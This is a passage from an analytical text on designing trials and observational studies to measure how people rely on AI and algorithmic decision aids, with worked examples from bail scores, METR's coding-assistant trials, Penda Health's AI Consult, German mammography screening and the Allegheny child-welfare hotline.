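This range was narrow enough to support some conclusions. Using the score alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. For new violent crime, it would also have produced more errors overall. Which system is better depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a release that leads to trouble. For new violent crime, the data support the judge alone if a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as such a release. For missed court dates, the threshold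 is 1.63. Below these thresholds the comparison is inconclusive, and the data don't support the score alone at any value the researchers tested.

Because the method needs only an output for each case, researchers can use it to test software that was not in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same facts to the language model Llama 3 and found that it, too, would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge. Estimating how judges would respond to advice from Llama 3 would still require a trial in which they saw its recommendations.

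A more basic objection is that this framework counts cash bail as the correct decision for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if cash bail does not prevent the crime. In the control group, 53 of the 238 people given cash bail committed a new crime anyway. For some of them, the judge's decision may have burdened them without protecting anyone.

Imai and colleagues use a finer classification. Safe people would not commit a crime whatever the judge decides, preventable cases are people who would commit one only under the more lenient decision, and risky people would commit one under either. A useful score should make the judge more lenient towards safe people and stricter in preventable cases. How it should affect decisions about risky people depends on the cost of detention and other considerations.

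This is closer to what a court wants to know, but it requires stronger assumptions. To estimate the size of the effects on each type, the researchers assume that they have all the information that influences both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. But the judge also reads a police account of the arrest and may hear about the person's job and family, and the researchers had none of this information. They test how much their results depend on the assumption, but randomly assigning the score cannot make it true, because the judge's decisions were not randomly assigned.

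## When a workplace trial cannot keep its groups comparable

Random assignment makes the groups in a workplace trial comparable on the first day, but they may not stay that way. Some people refuse to work without the aid, others ignore it, and others apply what they learned from it to cases they were supposed to handle alone. The supplier may also change the software during the trial. Investigators can detect most of these problems, but only if they record the right data from the start.

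### Refusal to work without the aid

Once an aid is popular, it becomes hard to find people who will work without it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it studied coding assistants, which write and change software on request. The study measured how long tasks took. It illustrates how a trial can fail to maintain a group without the aid, but provides no evidence about over-reliance.

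*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two METR trials. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR then randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. The second trial began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first.

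| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the results of the second trial unreliable. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

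Suppose that AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of a developer's 100 tasks and 50% on the other 40, and that all tasks are equally long. The average saving is 26%. If she doesn't submit half of the 40 tasks to the trial, it finds a saving of 20%, and if she submits none of them, it finds 10%. Random assignment still works for the tasks she submits, so the two groups look alike and investigators can't detect the problem from the trial data. They need a list of all her tasks, including those she never submitted.

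METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower limit on the benefit of AI. That conclusion assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, but METR warns that developers' estimates of the speed-up can be quite unreliable. Some developers may have held back tasks from the trial because AI makes them more pleasant rather than faster. METR is probably right about the direction of the error, but the data cannot show its size.

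Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem because they make the groups less comparable. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest of these tasks, the completed ones make work without AI look faster than it is.

This problem does appear in the data as a difference in completion rates, and investigators can calculate how much it could affect the result. Suppose that staff complete all 100 cases with a decision aid and make 12 errors, but complete 90 of 100 without it and make 18 errors. If they would have got all ten missing cases right, the unaided error rate is 18%. If they would have got all ten wrong, it is 28%. The aid therefore prevents between 6 and 16 errors per 100 cases.

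Hospitals and courts can avoid some of these difficulties because their staff do not choose which cases arrive. Software can assign every case before anyone looks at it, much as the case number did in Dane County. But staff can still decline to take part. In the later trial of AI Consult, the tool that checks patients' records at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues left out 570 patients because the clinicians who saw them had not consented. If the people who refuse to work unaided are the ones who depend on the aid most, a trial of everyone else will understate over-reliance.

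METR proposes six other approaches:

- Shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, could persuade more people to accept the lottery.
- A fixed task for everyone would prevent developers from choosing tasks, although it would also bring the study closer to a laboratory trial.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks. METR expects that more developers would then refuse to take part and that the estimate would be less precise.
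- Observational data could show how developers use AI. For example, METR has analysed 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with a coding assistant.
- Questionnaires could ask developers how much AI helps them.
- Tests of AI agents working alone could show which tasks they can complete.

Questionnaires avoid the refusals but depend on what people believe. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other subgroup, which METR suspects is because they had in mind its earlier findings of a gap between perceived and actual gains.

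METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with no unaided group. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training an AI model, using either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

In a trial that compares two AI models, everyone can keep using AI, but the trial cannot show how either model compares with no AI. A trial of decision aids with this design would have the same weakness as laboratory trials without an unaided control group, because it would not separate the harm of wrong advice from the lost benefit of right advice.

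### Learning from the aid in unaided work

Contamination occurs when the aid also affects the control group. If a trial assigns cases at random, each clinician works both with and without the aid, and may apply what she learned from an alert to control cases.

Suppose an aid reduces errors from 20% to 15%, and clinicians carry 40% of this improvement over to their unaided cases. Their unaided error rate falls to 18%, so the trial measures a benefit of 3 percentage points instead of 5. Detecting this smaller difference takes about (5/3)² ≈ 2.8 times as many cases. Adding cases makes the estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to 5 points.

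Agweyu and colleagues argue that contamination would make the effect look smaller. That is true if people learn from the aid, but long use could also weaken their unaided skills. If long use raises the unaided error rate from 20% to 23%, an aid that reduces errors to 15% will seem to prevent 8 errors per 100 cases instead of 5. This loss of skill also hides some of the harm from wrong advice, because the control group makes more errors.

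Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* reports an experiment on what people retained after working with AI. The economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. The lawyers later reviewed an application without AI. Among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, those who'd had access to an AI drafting assistant did better, but junior lawyers showed no average gain.

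If the investigators had instead assigned the assistant separately for each draft, experienced lawyers' unaided drafts might have improved too, which would have made the assistant look less useful for those lawyers than it was. The findings warrant some caution because only 91 of the lawyers completed the study and Google paid for it.

At Penda, one clinician told Korom and colleagues that better notes among users had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". The data are consistent with this. During the study, clinicians without the tool went from writing about 400 characters per visit to about 490, while those with it went from about 500 to 600. But the control group's first silent alert was red about as often at the end of the study as at the beginning, so any spillover did not noticeably reduce the problems that the tool detected in their work. Investigators cannot make this check if they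 switch the tool off in the control group instead of running it silently.

Contamination can also come from an earlier study. The trial by Agweyu and colleagues began on 22 April 2025 in the same network of clinics where the rollout studied by Korom and colleagues had ended four days earlier. If half of the trial's control group had already used AI Consult and remembered what they had learned from it, the trial would miss about half of the benefit that comes from learning.

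### Cases, people, sites or start dates

Investigators can randomly assign the aid to cases, people or whole sites. Randomising larger units can reduce contamination, but it usually makes the estimate less precise. Investigators can also give the aid to every site and randomise only the start dates, in what is called a stepped-wedge trial.

Consider an invented trial in 20 hospitals, each with 10 clinicians who handle 100 cases each. The aid is wrong in 2% of cases, so there are 20,000 cases in all, including 400 with wrong advice. Of the variation in errors, 1% lies between hospitals, 4% between clinicians in the same hospital and 95% between cases of the same clinician. If the lottery assigns hospitals, the data are worth as much as this number of independent cases:

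number of cases / (0.95 + 0.04 × cases per clinician + 0.01 × cases per hospital)

If the trial assigns clinicians within each hospital, the last term disappears, because both groups contain clinicians from every hospital. If it assigns each clinician's cases, only the 0.95 remains. Staggered starts require a longer formula. The figures below assume five equal periods, with five hospitals starting after each of the first four.

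| What the lottery assigns | Value of all 20,000 cases | Value of the 400 wrong-advice cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 21,000 | 420 | Clinicians apply what they learn to unaided cases |
| Clinicians | 4,000 | 390 | Colleagues share what they learn |
| Hospitals | 1,300 | 325 | With few hospitals, the groups may differ by chance |
| Start dates | 6,600 | 190 | Other changes over time can look like effects of the aid |

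Randomising clinicians instead of cases loses about four fifths of the information about the net effect, but very little of the information about over-reliance, because each clinician meets only two wrong-advice cases on average. Even if differences between clinicians made up 20% of the variation in responses to wrong advice, the 400 cases would still give as much information as about 340 independent ones. A trial designed to measure over-reliance should therefore usually randomise people rather than cases.

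Staggered starts measure the net effect well because each hospital serves as its own comparison, but they work poorly for wrong-advice cases because the investigators must also use the data to separate the aid's effect from general changes over time. The figure of 6,600 holds only if time affects all hospitals equally. If each hospital's error rate also drifts slightly on its own, adding 0.5% to the variation, the figure falls to about 3,300. The design is attractive mainly because a hospital that would refuse to go without the aid may agree to wait for it.

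Penda assigned the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Korom and colleagues explain that the clinics serve different populations, so assigning the tool by clinic would have mixed its effect with differences between patients. It also would not have prevented all contamination, because clinicians work at more than one clinic.

Patients can also see clinicians from both groups, for example when shifts change. Korom and colleagues excluded 1,166 such visits. Agweyu and colleagues excluded 306, plus 254 visits in which a patient saw several clinicians from the same group. Patients who see several clinicians may be sicker than average, so excluding them could in principle bias the results. But at the trial's overall rate, the 560 visits Agweyu and colleagues excluded would include about 12 treatment failures, compared with 196 in the main analysis, so the exclusions would matter only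 if these patients were much sicker than the rest.

### People who do not use the aid

The first version of AI Consult gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then made the tool run automatically and required clinicians to acknowledge red alerts. Korom and colleagues report that this did not fully work at first, because slow software delayed the alerts in many clinics and some clinicians wrote up visits after the patient had left to collect medicines. Clinicians can therefore fail to use a tool for reasons other than distrust.

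Suppose that a trial assigns clinicians to an aid, but those who would use it handle only 60% of the cases:

| Clinicians | Share of cases | Errors without the aid | Errors if assigned the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use it | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Would ignore it | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 16% | 11.2% |

In the aided group, clinicians who used the aid had an error rate of 12%, compared with 10% for those who didn't, which makes the aid appear to cause errors. Comparing users with the whole control group, whose error rate was 16%, shows a benefit of 4 percentage points, half the true benefit to users. Both comparisons are misleading because the clinicians who choose to use the aid would make more errors than the others without it.

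Analysis by assignment, also called intention-to-treat analysis, compares everyone assigned the aid with everyone assigned to work without it. The group assigned the aid makes 11.2 errors per 100 cases and the other group makes 16, a difference of 4.8. A hospital can expect the same reduction if it introduces the aid in the same way and its staff ignore it equally often.

To find the effect among compliers, the people who use the aid if and only if the lottery gives it to them, investigators divide this difference by the difference in use:

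effect among compliers = difference by assignment / (share using the aid in the aided group − share using it in the control group)

Here the effect among compliers is 4.8/0.6 = 8 points, which matches the fall from 20% to 12%. Dividing also widens the confidence interval, so an interval of 1.6 to 8 points by assignment would become about 2.7 to 13.3 points for compliers. The second term in the denominator is needed when some of the control group get access. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, a configuration error gave some control clinicians the tool, but this affected only 45 visits.

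The division is valid only if assignment affects errors solely through use of the aid, so investigators must define use carefully. A clinician who reads an alert and rejects it has still used the aid, because the alert may have made her reconsider the case. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians followed 19.5% of the 1,000 reviewed red alerts completely, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. Dividing by the share of alerts that clinicians followed would attribute the whole effect to those alerts and exaggerate the benefit of following one.

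The review also suggests that clinicians relied on the alerts too little. The expert panel considered 91.8% of the alerts at least mostly safe and appropriate, but judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians followed only 195 alerts completely, so at least 521 of the unjustified responses were to alerts they followed partly or not at all.

### Changes during the trial

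An aid may have different thresholds, faster software or more experienced users at the end of a trial than at the beginning. The average effect over the whole trial then combines these different conditions and does not describe the aid as any hospital would use it. Investigators can check whether the effect changed by calculating it separately for each period.

Penda treated the first month, from 30 January to 28 February 2025, as an induction period and based its main results on the seven weeks that followed. The last column below uses the published intervals to roughly estimate the probability of a change at least this large occurring by chance if the tool's effect had stayed the same.

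| Errors in | Reduction in first month | Reduction in main period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% | 0.04 |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 0.6 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 0.18 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 0.07 |

The larger effects in the main period, which Korom and colleagues treat as evidence that coaching works, are weaker evidence than they look because chance could explain much of the change in diagnosis and treatment. During the first month, Penda also revised the instructions that determined when alerts appeared and cut the average response time to under three seconds, and clinicians gained a month of practice. To separate the effect of coaching from these changes, Penda would have had to give coaching to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians who had the tool.

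Investigators can prevent some of this by freezing the software during the trial. If the supplier has to change it, the investigators can keep the old version running in the background to see which cases would have received different advice. They need at least to record which version handled each case. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their first patients in April but identify their model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, so either the model changed after the first weeks or the label is inexact.

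Effects that grow with use cause particular trouble in trials with staggered starts. Suppose that clinic A starts in the second month and clinic B in the third, and that the aid prevents 6 errors per 100 cases in a clinic's first month of use and 16 in its second. A standard analysis allows for differences between clinics and between months, but assumes that the aid's effect is constant. It combines two comparisons:

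- In the second month, A has the aid and B does not. A improves by 6 points more than B, which is the correct effect for a first month.
- In the third month, B starts and improves by 6 points, while A improves by a further 10. The analysis treats A as the comparison because its assignment has not changed, and finds an effect of 6 − 10 = −4 points.

The average of 6 and −4 is 1, so the analysis estimates that the aid prevents 1 error per 100 cases, although it never prevented fewer than 6. Investigators can avoid this by comparing each clinic only with clinics that have not yet started using the aid, or by estimating a separate effect for each month of use. Both methods need more data.

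### Knowing that someone is watching

People often take more care when they know that someone will examine their work. Observing both groups equally keeps the comparison fair, but the result may not hold in ordinary work. Suppose that, in cases where the aid's advice would be wrong, clinicians normally make errors 20% of the time without the aid and 40% with it. Under observation they check more, and the rates fall to 15% and 25%. In the trial, wrong advice therefore adds 10 errors per 100 such cases, compared with 20 in ordinary work.

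Managers at Penda also observed the groups unequally, because they ranked clinicians by unresolved alerts only in the group with the tool. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and the supervision.

The ranking gave clinicians a reason to clear alerts, which they could do by changing either the treatment or the record. By the end of the study, the share of visits left with a red alert was about 20 points lower with the tool than without it, but diagnostic errors were only 5.5 points lower and treatment errors 7.2 points lower. Some of this gap is expected, because many alerts were wrong or concerned something else. But the 10% of clinicians with the fewest unresolved alerts had reached a rate of zero. Anyone who clears every alert from an imperfect tool must sometimes be following bad advice or editing the record just to clear the alert.

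Korom and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own measurements. Two language models that graded the visits found 21.5% and 19.1% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the physicians found 12.7% fewer. AI Consult is itself based on a language model, so clinicians may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly.

The later trial used no extra incentives to promote the tool, and its expert panel still rated the notes of clinicians with AI Consult more highly. The odds of a higher rating for the recorded diagnosis, for example, were 1.74 times as high. Better notes therefore do not require supervision. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the panel may partly have been grading the tool's own text. The measure of treatment failure depends less on the wording of the notes, because research assistants asked about it by telephone without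 knowing the patient's group. The trial found no clear benefit on this outcome, estimating 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

The two studies also differ in their funding and in OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI funded the first study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 physicians who rated the visits, although these physicians did not know which visits involved the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial. OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda. The study in which OpenAI was more involved had the more favourable results, but it also included coaching and judged care from written records, so the contrast does not prove that funding influenced the findings.

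To detect effects of observation, investigators can run the aid silently for some months before they announce the trial. If the control group's error rate drops when the trial begins, observation is a likely cause, and if the rate then rises again, the later months better reflect ordinary work. At Penda, the silent recordings for the control group began with the rollout, so investigators cannot tell from them whether the group wrote longer notes because its members were being watched, because they talked to colleagues who had the tool, or because something else changed that spring.

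## What records, natural experiments and observation add

A hospital that has already given an aid to all its staff will rarely take it away from half of them for a trial. But the software may have stored its output for every case, and a fault or rule change may have led it to give different advice on similar cases. Researchers can also watch people at work and ask why they followed the aid or rejected it. Researchers don't assign the aid at random in these studies, so they need some other reason to think that the cases they compare are alike.

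### Agreement and override records

The cheapest figure to collect is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the aid's output. It says little without the right answers. Suppose that three hospitals each have 1,000 cases with two possible answers, and that staff at all three agree with the aid 95% of the time:

| Hospital | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs followed | Right outputs rejected | Wrong decisions |
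|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff accept 95% of outputs, right or wrong | 100 | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| Staff reject the wrong outputs and no others | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff ignore the aid, but the cases are easy | 30 | 1 | 21 | 22 |

The first hospital has a serious problem with over-reliance, the second has none, and at the third the aid has no influence. To tell them apart, reviewers could take a random sample of 100 cases in which staff agreed with the aid. They would find about ten wrong outputs at the first hospital and hardly any at the other two. Running the aid in silent mode for a few weeks, with its output recorded but hidden from staff, would identify the third hospital, because agreement there would stay at 95%.

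A German study allows a rough version of this last check. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, an observational study of 461,818 women in the national screening programme. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a consensus conference discussed it if either found it suspicious. An AI tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. Of the tagged mammograms that at least one radiologist reported in the AI's own viewing software, 94.8% did not go to a conference, compared with 94.9% of those that both radiologists reported in their usual software without AI. Nearly all of the agreement with the tag therefore probably came from easy mammograms. However, the two groups were not randomly assigned, and some radiologists in the second had already seen the tag in their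 worklist.

High override rates are just as hard to interpret. Suppose that prescribing software shows 1,000 alerts, 100 of which concern a real danger, and that doctors override 900. If they override only the false alerts, all 900 overrides are right. If they instead dismiss nine in ten alerts without reading them, they override about 90 warnings of a real danger and change about 90 safe orders unnecessarily. The override rate is 90% in both cases, but a pharmacist who checked 100 randomly chosen overrides would find no real dangers in the first case and about ten in the second. Asking doctors to give a reason for each override helps less, because a doctor in a hurry can pick any reason just to close the window.

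In PRAIM, the viewing software also showed an alert when a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious and the AI had classified it as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 mammograms, changed their assessment of 1,077 and rejected the alert for the other 1,156, or 52%. The changed assessments led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Only follow-up over two to three years will show how many of the rejected alerts concerned a cancer. If 1% of them did, radiologists rejected about 5% of the correct alerts, and if 10% did, they rejected 36%.

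These alerts are easier to interpret than most records because the radiologist made her own judgement before seeing them, so accepting one meant changing her mind. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, used the same order in a trivia tournament. Teams gave their own answer, then saw suggestions from two AI systems and gave a final answer. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer and the other suggested the correct one, the team failed to use the correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Records without the first answer would show such a team agreeing with an AI, even though the AI had not changed the team's answer. Trivia players are not working with patients or defendants, but records of that work would also be easier to interpret if they included the person's judgement before seeing the AI's advice.

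A useful record contains the aid's output and software version, whether and when the person saw the output, any answer they gave before seeing it, their final decision and the outcome. Most aids show their advice from the start, so there is no earlier answer to record. Without one, investigators have to review cases where people agreed with the aid, where they overrode it and where it showed nothing.

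### A fault that showed call workers wrong scores

In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control changes what some people see, ideally for reasons unrelated to their cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied such an event at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on hundreds of facts in public records. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scores 18 or more, the software flags the case, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

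A fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so workers sometimes saw a wrong score. The researchers later recalculated what the score should have been. In this study, "correct" means correctly calculated, because a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child.

There are two ways to compare the decisions, and they answer different questions. Take these invented figures:

| Correct score | Score shown | Cases investigated |
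|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 30% |
| 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 18 | 18 | 75% |

The first two rows have the same score on the screen, but workers investigate twice as many of the riskier cases, so they must be using other information. The score still misleads them when it is wrong. The last two rows have the same correct score, and showing the wrong one causes workers to investigate 15 fewer cases per 100.

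De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among cases shown a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. When they compared cases with the same correct score, the fault also seemed to do little harm. Workers investigated cases that deserved a flag at roughly the same rate whatever score appeared, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

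A later analysis gives a reason for caution about treating this as strong evidence that workers avoid omission errors. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a second version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared cases with the same correct score, allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the score on the screen was too low. A low score is unlikely to make workers keener to investigate. It is more likely that the fault tended to affect families who were at higher risk than even their correct score suggested. After an investigation, these families were also much more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened.

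The fault was therefore not random, and the extra risk in the affected cases can hide the harm. Suppose that workers would investigate 80% of the affected cases if they saw the correct score, and 60% of other cases with that score. If the fault lowers the 80% to 70%, it causes ten omissions per 100 affected cases, yet workers still investigate affected cases more often than unaffected ones, at 70% against 60%. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that workers avoided errors of omission, but their data support only the weaker conclusion that workers did not follow the score blindly. To measure the harm, they would have had to rerun the fault on calls from before August 2016, when nobody saw a score, and find out how often workers investigated such families unaided. Neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault.

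There is less evidence on commission errors. The 2020 paper reports that workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, which suggests that they recognised some wrong flags. But the 2022 analysis contains only 41 cases flagged by mistake, and with that number a rate of 57% has a 95% interval from about 42% to 72%, so the difference from 66% may be due to chance.

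The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for wrongly flagged cases as for similar cases with no flag (p = 0.02, which misses the paper's threshold of 0.01). Investigations of these cases also seemed to lead to services less often. Fogliato and colleagues take this as a hint of automation bias. The approval rule could equally explain it, because a worker who doubts a flag may still investigate to avoid having to persuade a supervisor. The family faces a needless investigation either way, but training workers to be more sceptical would help only if they had believed the flag.

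### Judges who depart from recommendations

Mistakes in court paperwork have produced a similar natural experiment. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by Bushway and colleagues (2012) of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, judges became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. They did not simply defer, then, and some may have wanted to be lenient anyway and found support in the mistake. Because people made the errors, the study concerns official advice in general, not automated advice specifically.

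Other studies examine which recommendations judges reject. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Albright (2019) found that judges in whiter counties of Kentucky followed pretrial risk scores more closely, and that judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black. A court's overall override rate can hide such a difference. If the two groups are equally large, a judge who overrides 30% of these ratings for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants has the same average rate as one who overrides 20% for both.

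Selective labels make it harder to tell whether an override was a mistake. A court that judges overrides by their known failures will find mistakes only among decisions to release, because nobody learns which detentions were needless. This could push judges to follow high scores and override low ones.

### Radiologists who chose when to use the AI

PRAIM compared women whose radiologists used AI to read their mammograms with women whose radiologists did not, but the radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI's viewing software or their usual software. Eisemann and colleagues put a mammogram in the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists submitted the report in the AI software.

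The researchers learned from feedback sessions during the study that radiologists' choice of software sometimes depended on the AI's own prediction. The "normal" tag was already visible in the worklist, and some radiologists read all the tagged mammograms in the AI software before switching to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the consensus conference went more smoothly if everyone had marked the images in the same program, and because for part of the study the AI software could not enlarge all four images at once.

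The AI tagged 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Only 45 of the 2,881 cancers were in mammograms tagged normal, so the control group had more than its share of the cancers. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore underestimate how many cancers radiologists find with AI.

Eisemann and colleagues replaced their planned analysis. They ran simulations to find a method that could remove this bias, and chose overlap weighting. For each mammogram, they estimated the probability *e* that its radiologists would use the AI software, given the tag and which radiologists were reading. They then gave each mammogram this weight:

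weight in the AI group = 1 − e; weight in the control group = e

Suppose one pair of radiologists uses the AI software for 95 of 100 tagged mammograms. Those 95 have a total weight of 95 × 0.05 = 4.75, and the other 5 have a total of 5 × 0.95 = 4.75, so the two groups balance. A pair that uses the software for 50 of 100 contributes a weight of 25 to each group. The method gives the most weight to radiologists who often read both with and without the software, because they offer the best comparison.

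The adjustment matters a great deal, as calculations from the published counts show:

| Adjustment | Cancers found with AI, compared with control group | Women recalled with AI, compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8% | +16% |
| For the AI's tag | +23% | +28% |
| For the tag and the radiologists (published result) | +17.6% | −2.5% |

The 95% interval is 5.7% to 30.8% for the published increase in detection and −6.5% to +1.7% for the change in recalls. Detection rises in every row, although the size of the rise varies. The result for recalls changes direction only when the analysis accounts for who read the mammograms. Radiologists who favoured the AI software seem to have recalled more women in general. Anyone who adjusted only for the obvious problem, the tag, would have concluded that the AI greatly increased recalls.

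Even the full adjustment cannot account for what a radiologist noticed in an image before choosing the software. Eisemann and colleagues tested for leftover bias by estimating the effect of a placebo, which should be zero. They found 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%, and concluded that no bias remained, but the interval is too wide to exclude moderate bias. The study's affiliations include Vara, which makes the AI.

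The tagged mammograms give a possible sign of omission errors. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group and 25 among the 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The AI group's rate was 0.55 times the control group's (95% interval about 0.31 to 1.00). This would be expected if the tag made radiologists search less carefully.

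But a radiologist who opened a tagged mammogram in the AI software and noticed something suspicious had good reasons to switch to the usual software before submitting the report. If both readers switched, the mammogram moved to the control group, along with any cancer it showed. We cannot tell from the counts alone which explanation is right. Records of which software each radiologist opened first could help, as could a later count of cancers not found at screening.

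Radiologists using the AI software spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms it tagged as unremarkable and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The tag may not explain this difference, because unremarkable images are quick to read anyway and the researchers could not measure reading times in the usual software for comparison.

### Colonoscopies before and after the introduction of AI

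Researchers without a control group can compare the same workplace before and after it adopts an aid, as Budzyń and colleagues did in the Polish colonoscopy study. The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the aid arrived, a relative fall of 21%. If the aid caused this fall, doctors became worse at finding adenomas on their own within a few months.

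Researchers can test whether a different mix of patients could explain the fall by calculating how much the mix would have had to change. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 35% of older patients and 15% of younger ones. If only the age mix changed, the share of older patients would have had to drop from 67% to 37% to produce the whole fall. Such a drop would be easy to see in the records. Smaller changes in age, sex and the reason for the examination could still combine to explain part of the result.

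The patients examined without AI may also differ once the aid is available. Before its introduction they include everyone, but afterwards they include only those whom a person or rule assigned to an examination without it. If doctors reserve the aid for patients they expect to have adenomas, the remaining patients will have fewer adenomas. Readers of a before-and-after study therefore need to know how the later patients came to be examined without the aid.

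A comparison with centres that did not introduce the aid would remove changes that affected everyone, such as a new referral rule or the season:

effect = (after − before, centres with the aid) − (after − before, other centres)

If detection at the other centres fell from 28% to 25% over the same months, the effect would be −6 − (−3) = −3 percentage points, half the raw fall. This assumes that all the centres would have followed the same trend without the aid. Several months of earlier data would show whether their trends had matched before.

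If the aid did cause the fall in detection, doctors may have lost some of their skill, or they may have got used to searching less and needed time to readjust when the aid was off. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and Mouloua, people detected more failures after only ten minutes of manual work, which suggests that habits can change quickly. If detection at the Polish centres recovered after a few examinations without AI, habit would be the better explanation. Neither explanation involves following wrong advice, so the 6-point fall does not measure over-reliance.

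### What workers know that the score does not

Investigators must decide what counts as a right decision before they can count errors, and watching people work can show that the investigators chose the wrong standard. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours at the Allegheny County hotline, observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They found that workers' reliance on the software's score was guided by information about a family that the software lacked, beliefs about what the software could do, pressure from the organisation, and a mismatch between what the score predicts and what workers have to decide.

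The mismatch has direct consequences for measurement. The score predicts events such as a child's later removal from home, whereas a worker has to decide whether this call needs an investigation. Suppose that 100 calls have low scores, that the child is in danger now in 20 of them, and that 3 of these 20 children are later removed. One worker investigates the 20 children in danger, and another follows the low score every time:

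| What counts as a right decision | Errors by the worker who overrides 20 scores | Errors by the worker who follows all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating only children who are later removed | 17 | 3 |
| Investigating only children in danger now | 0 | 20 |

By the first standard, the careful worker appears to rely too little on the score, while the second shows that her colleague relies on it far too much. The first standard also favours the score because, in the county's data, removal follows an investigation. A wrongly ignored call is therefore less likely to end in removal, so a low score will more often seem right.

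Workers may also reject a score because they consider it unfair. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who thought that a prison term ten years ago had no bearing on a family's present situation. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that following the score alone would have led to investigations in 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of other cases, a gap of 15 percentage points. When workers made the decisions with access to the score, the gap was 9 points (62% and 53%). It had also been 9 points before the software was introduced, so workers prevented the score from widening the gap but did not narrow it. Ignoring an old conviction may make decisions fairer but predictions worse, and a study that counts only wrong predictions would miss the gain in fairness.

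Kawakami and colleagues also report that the call screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor, who sees the score too, makes the final decision. The fault study largely leaves out this second step. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit call workers with correcting wrong scores, but supervisors may have made some of the corrections. If so, a screener working alone in an experiment would catch fewer errors than the records suggest.

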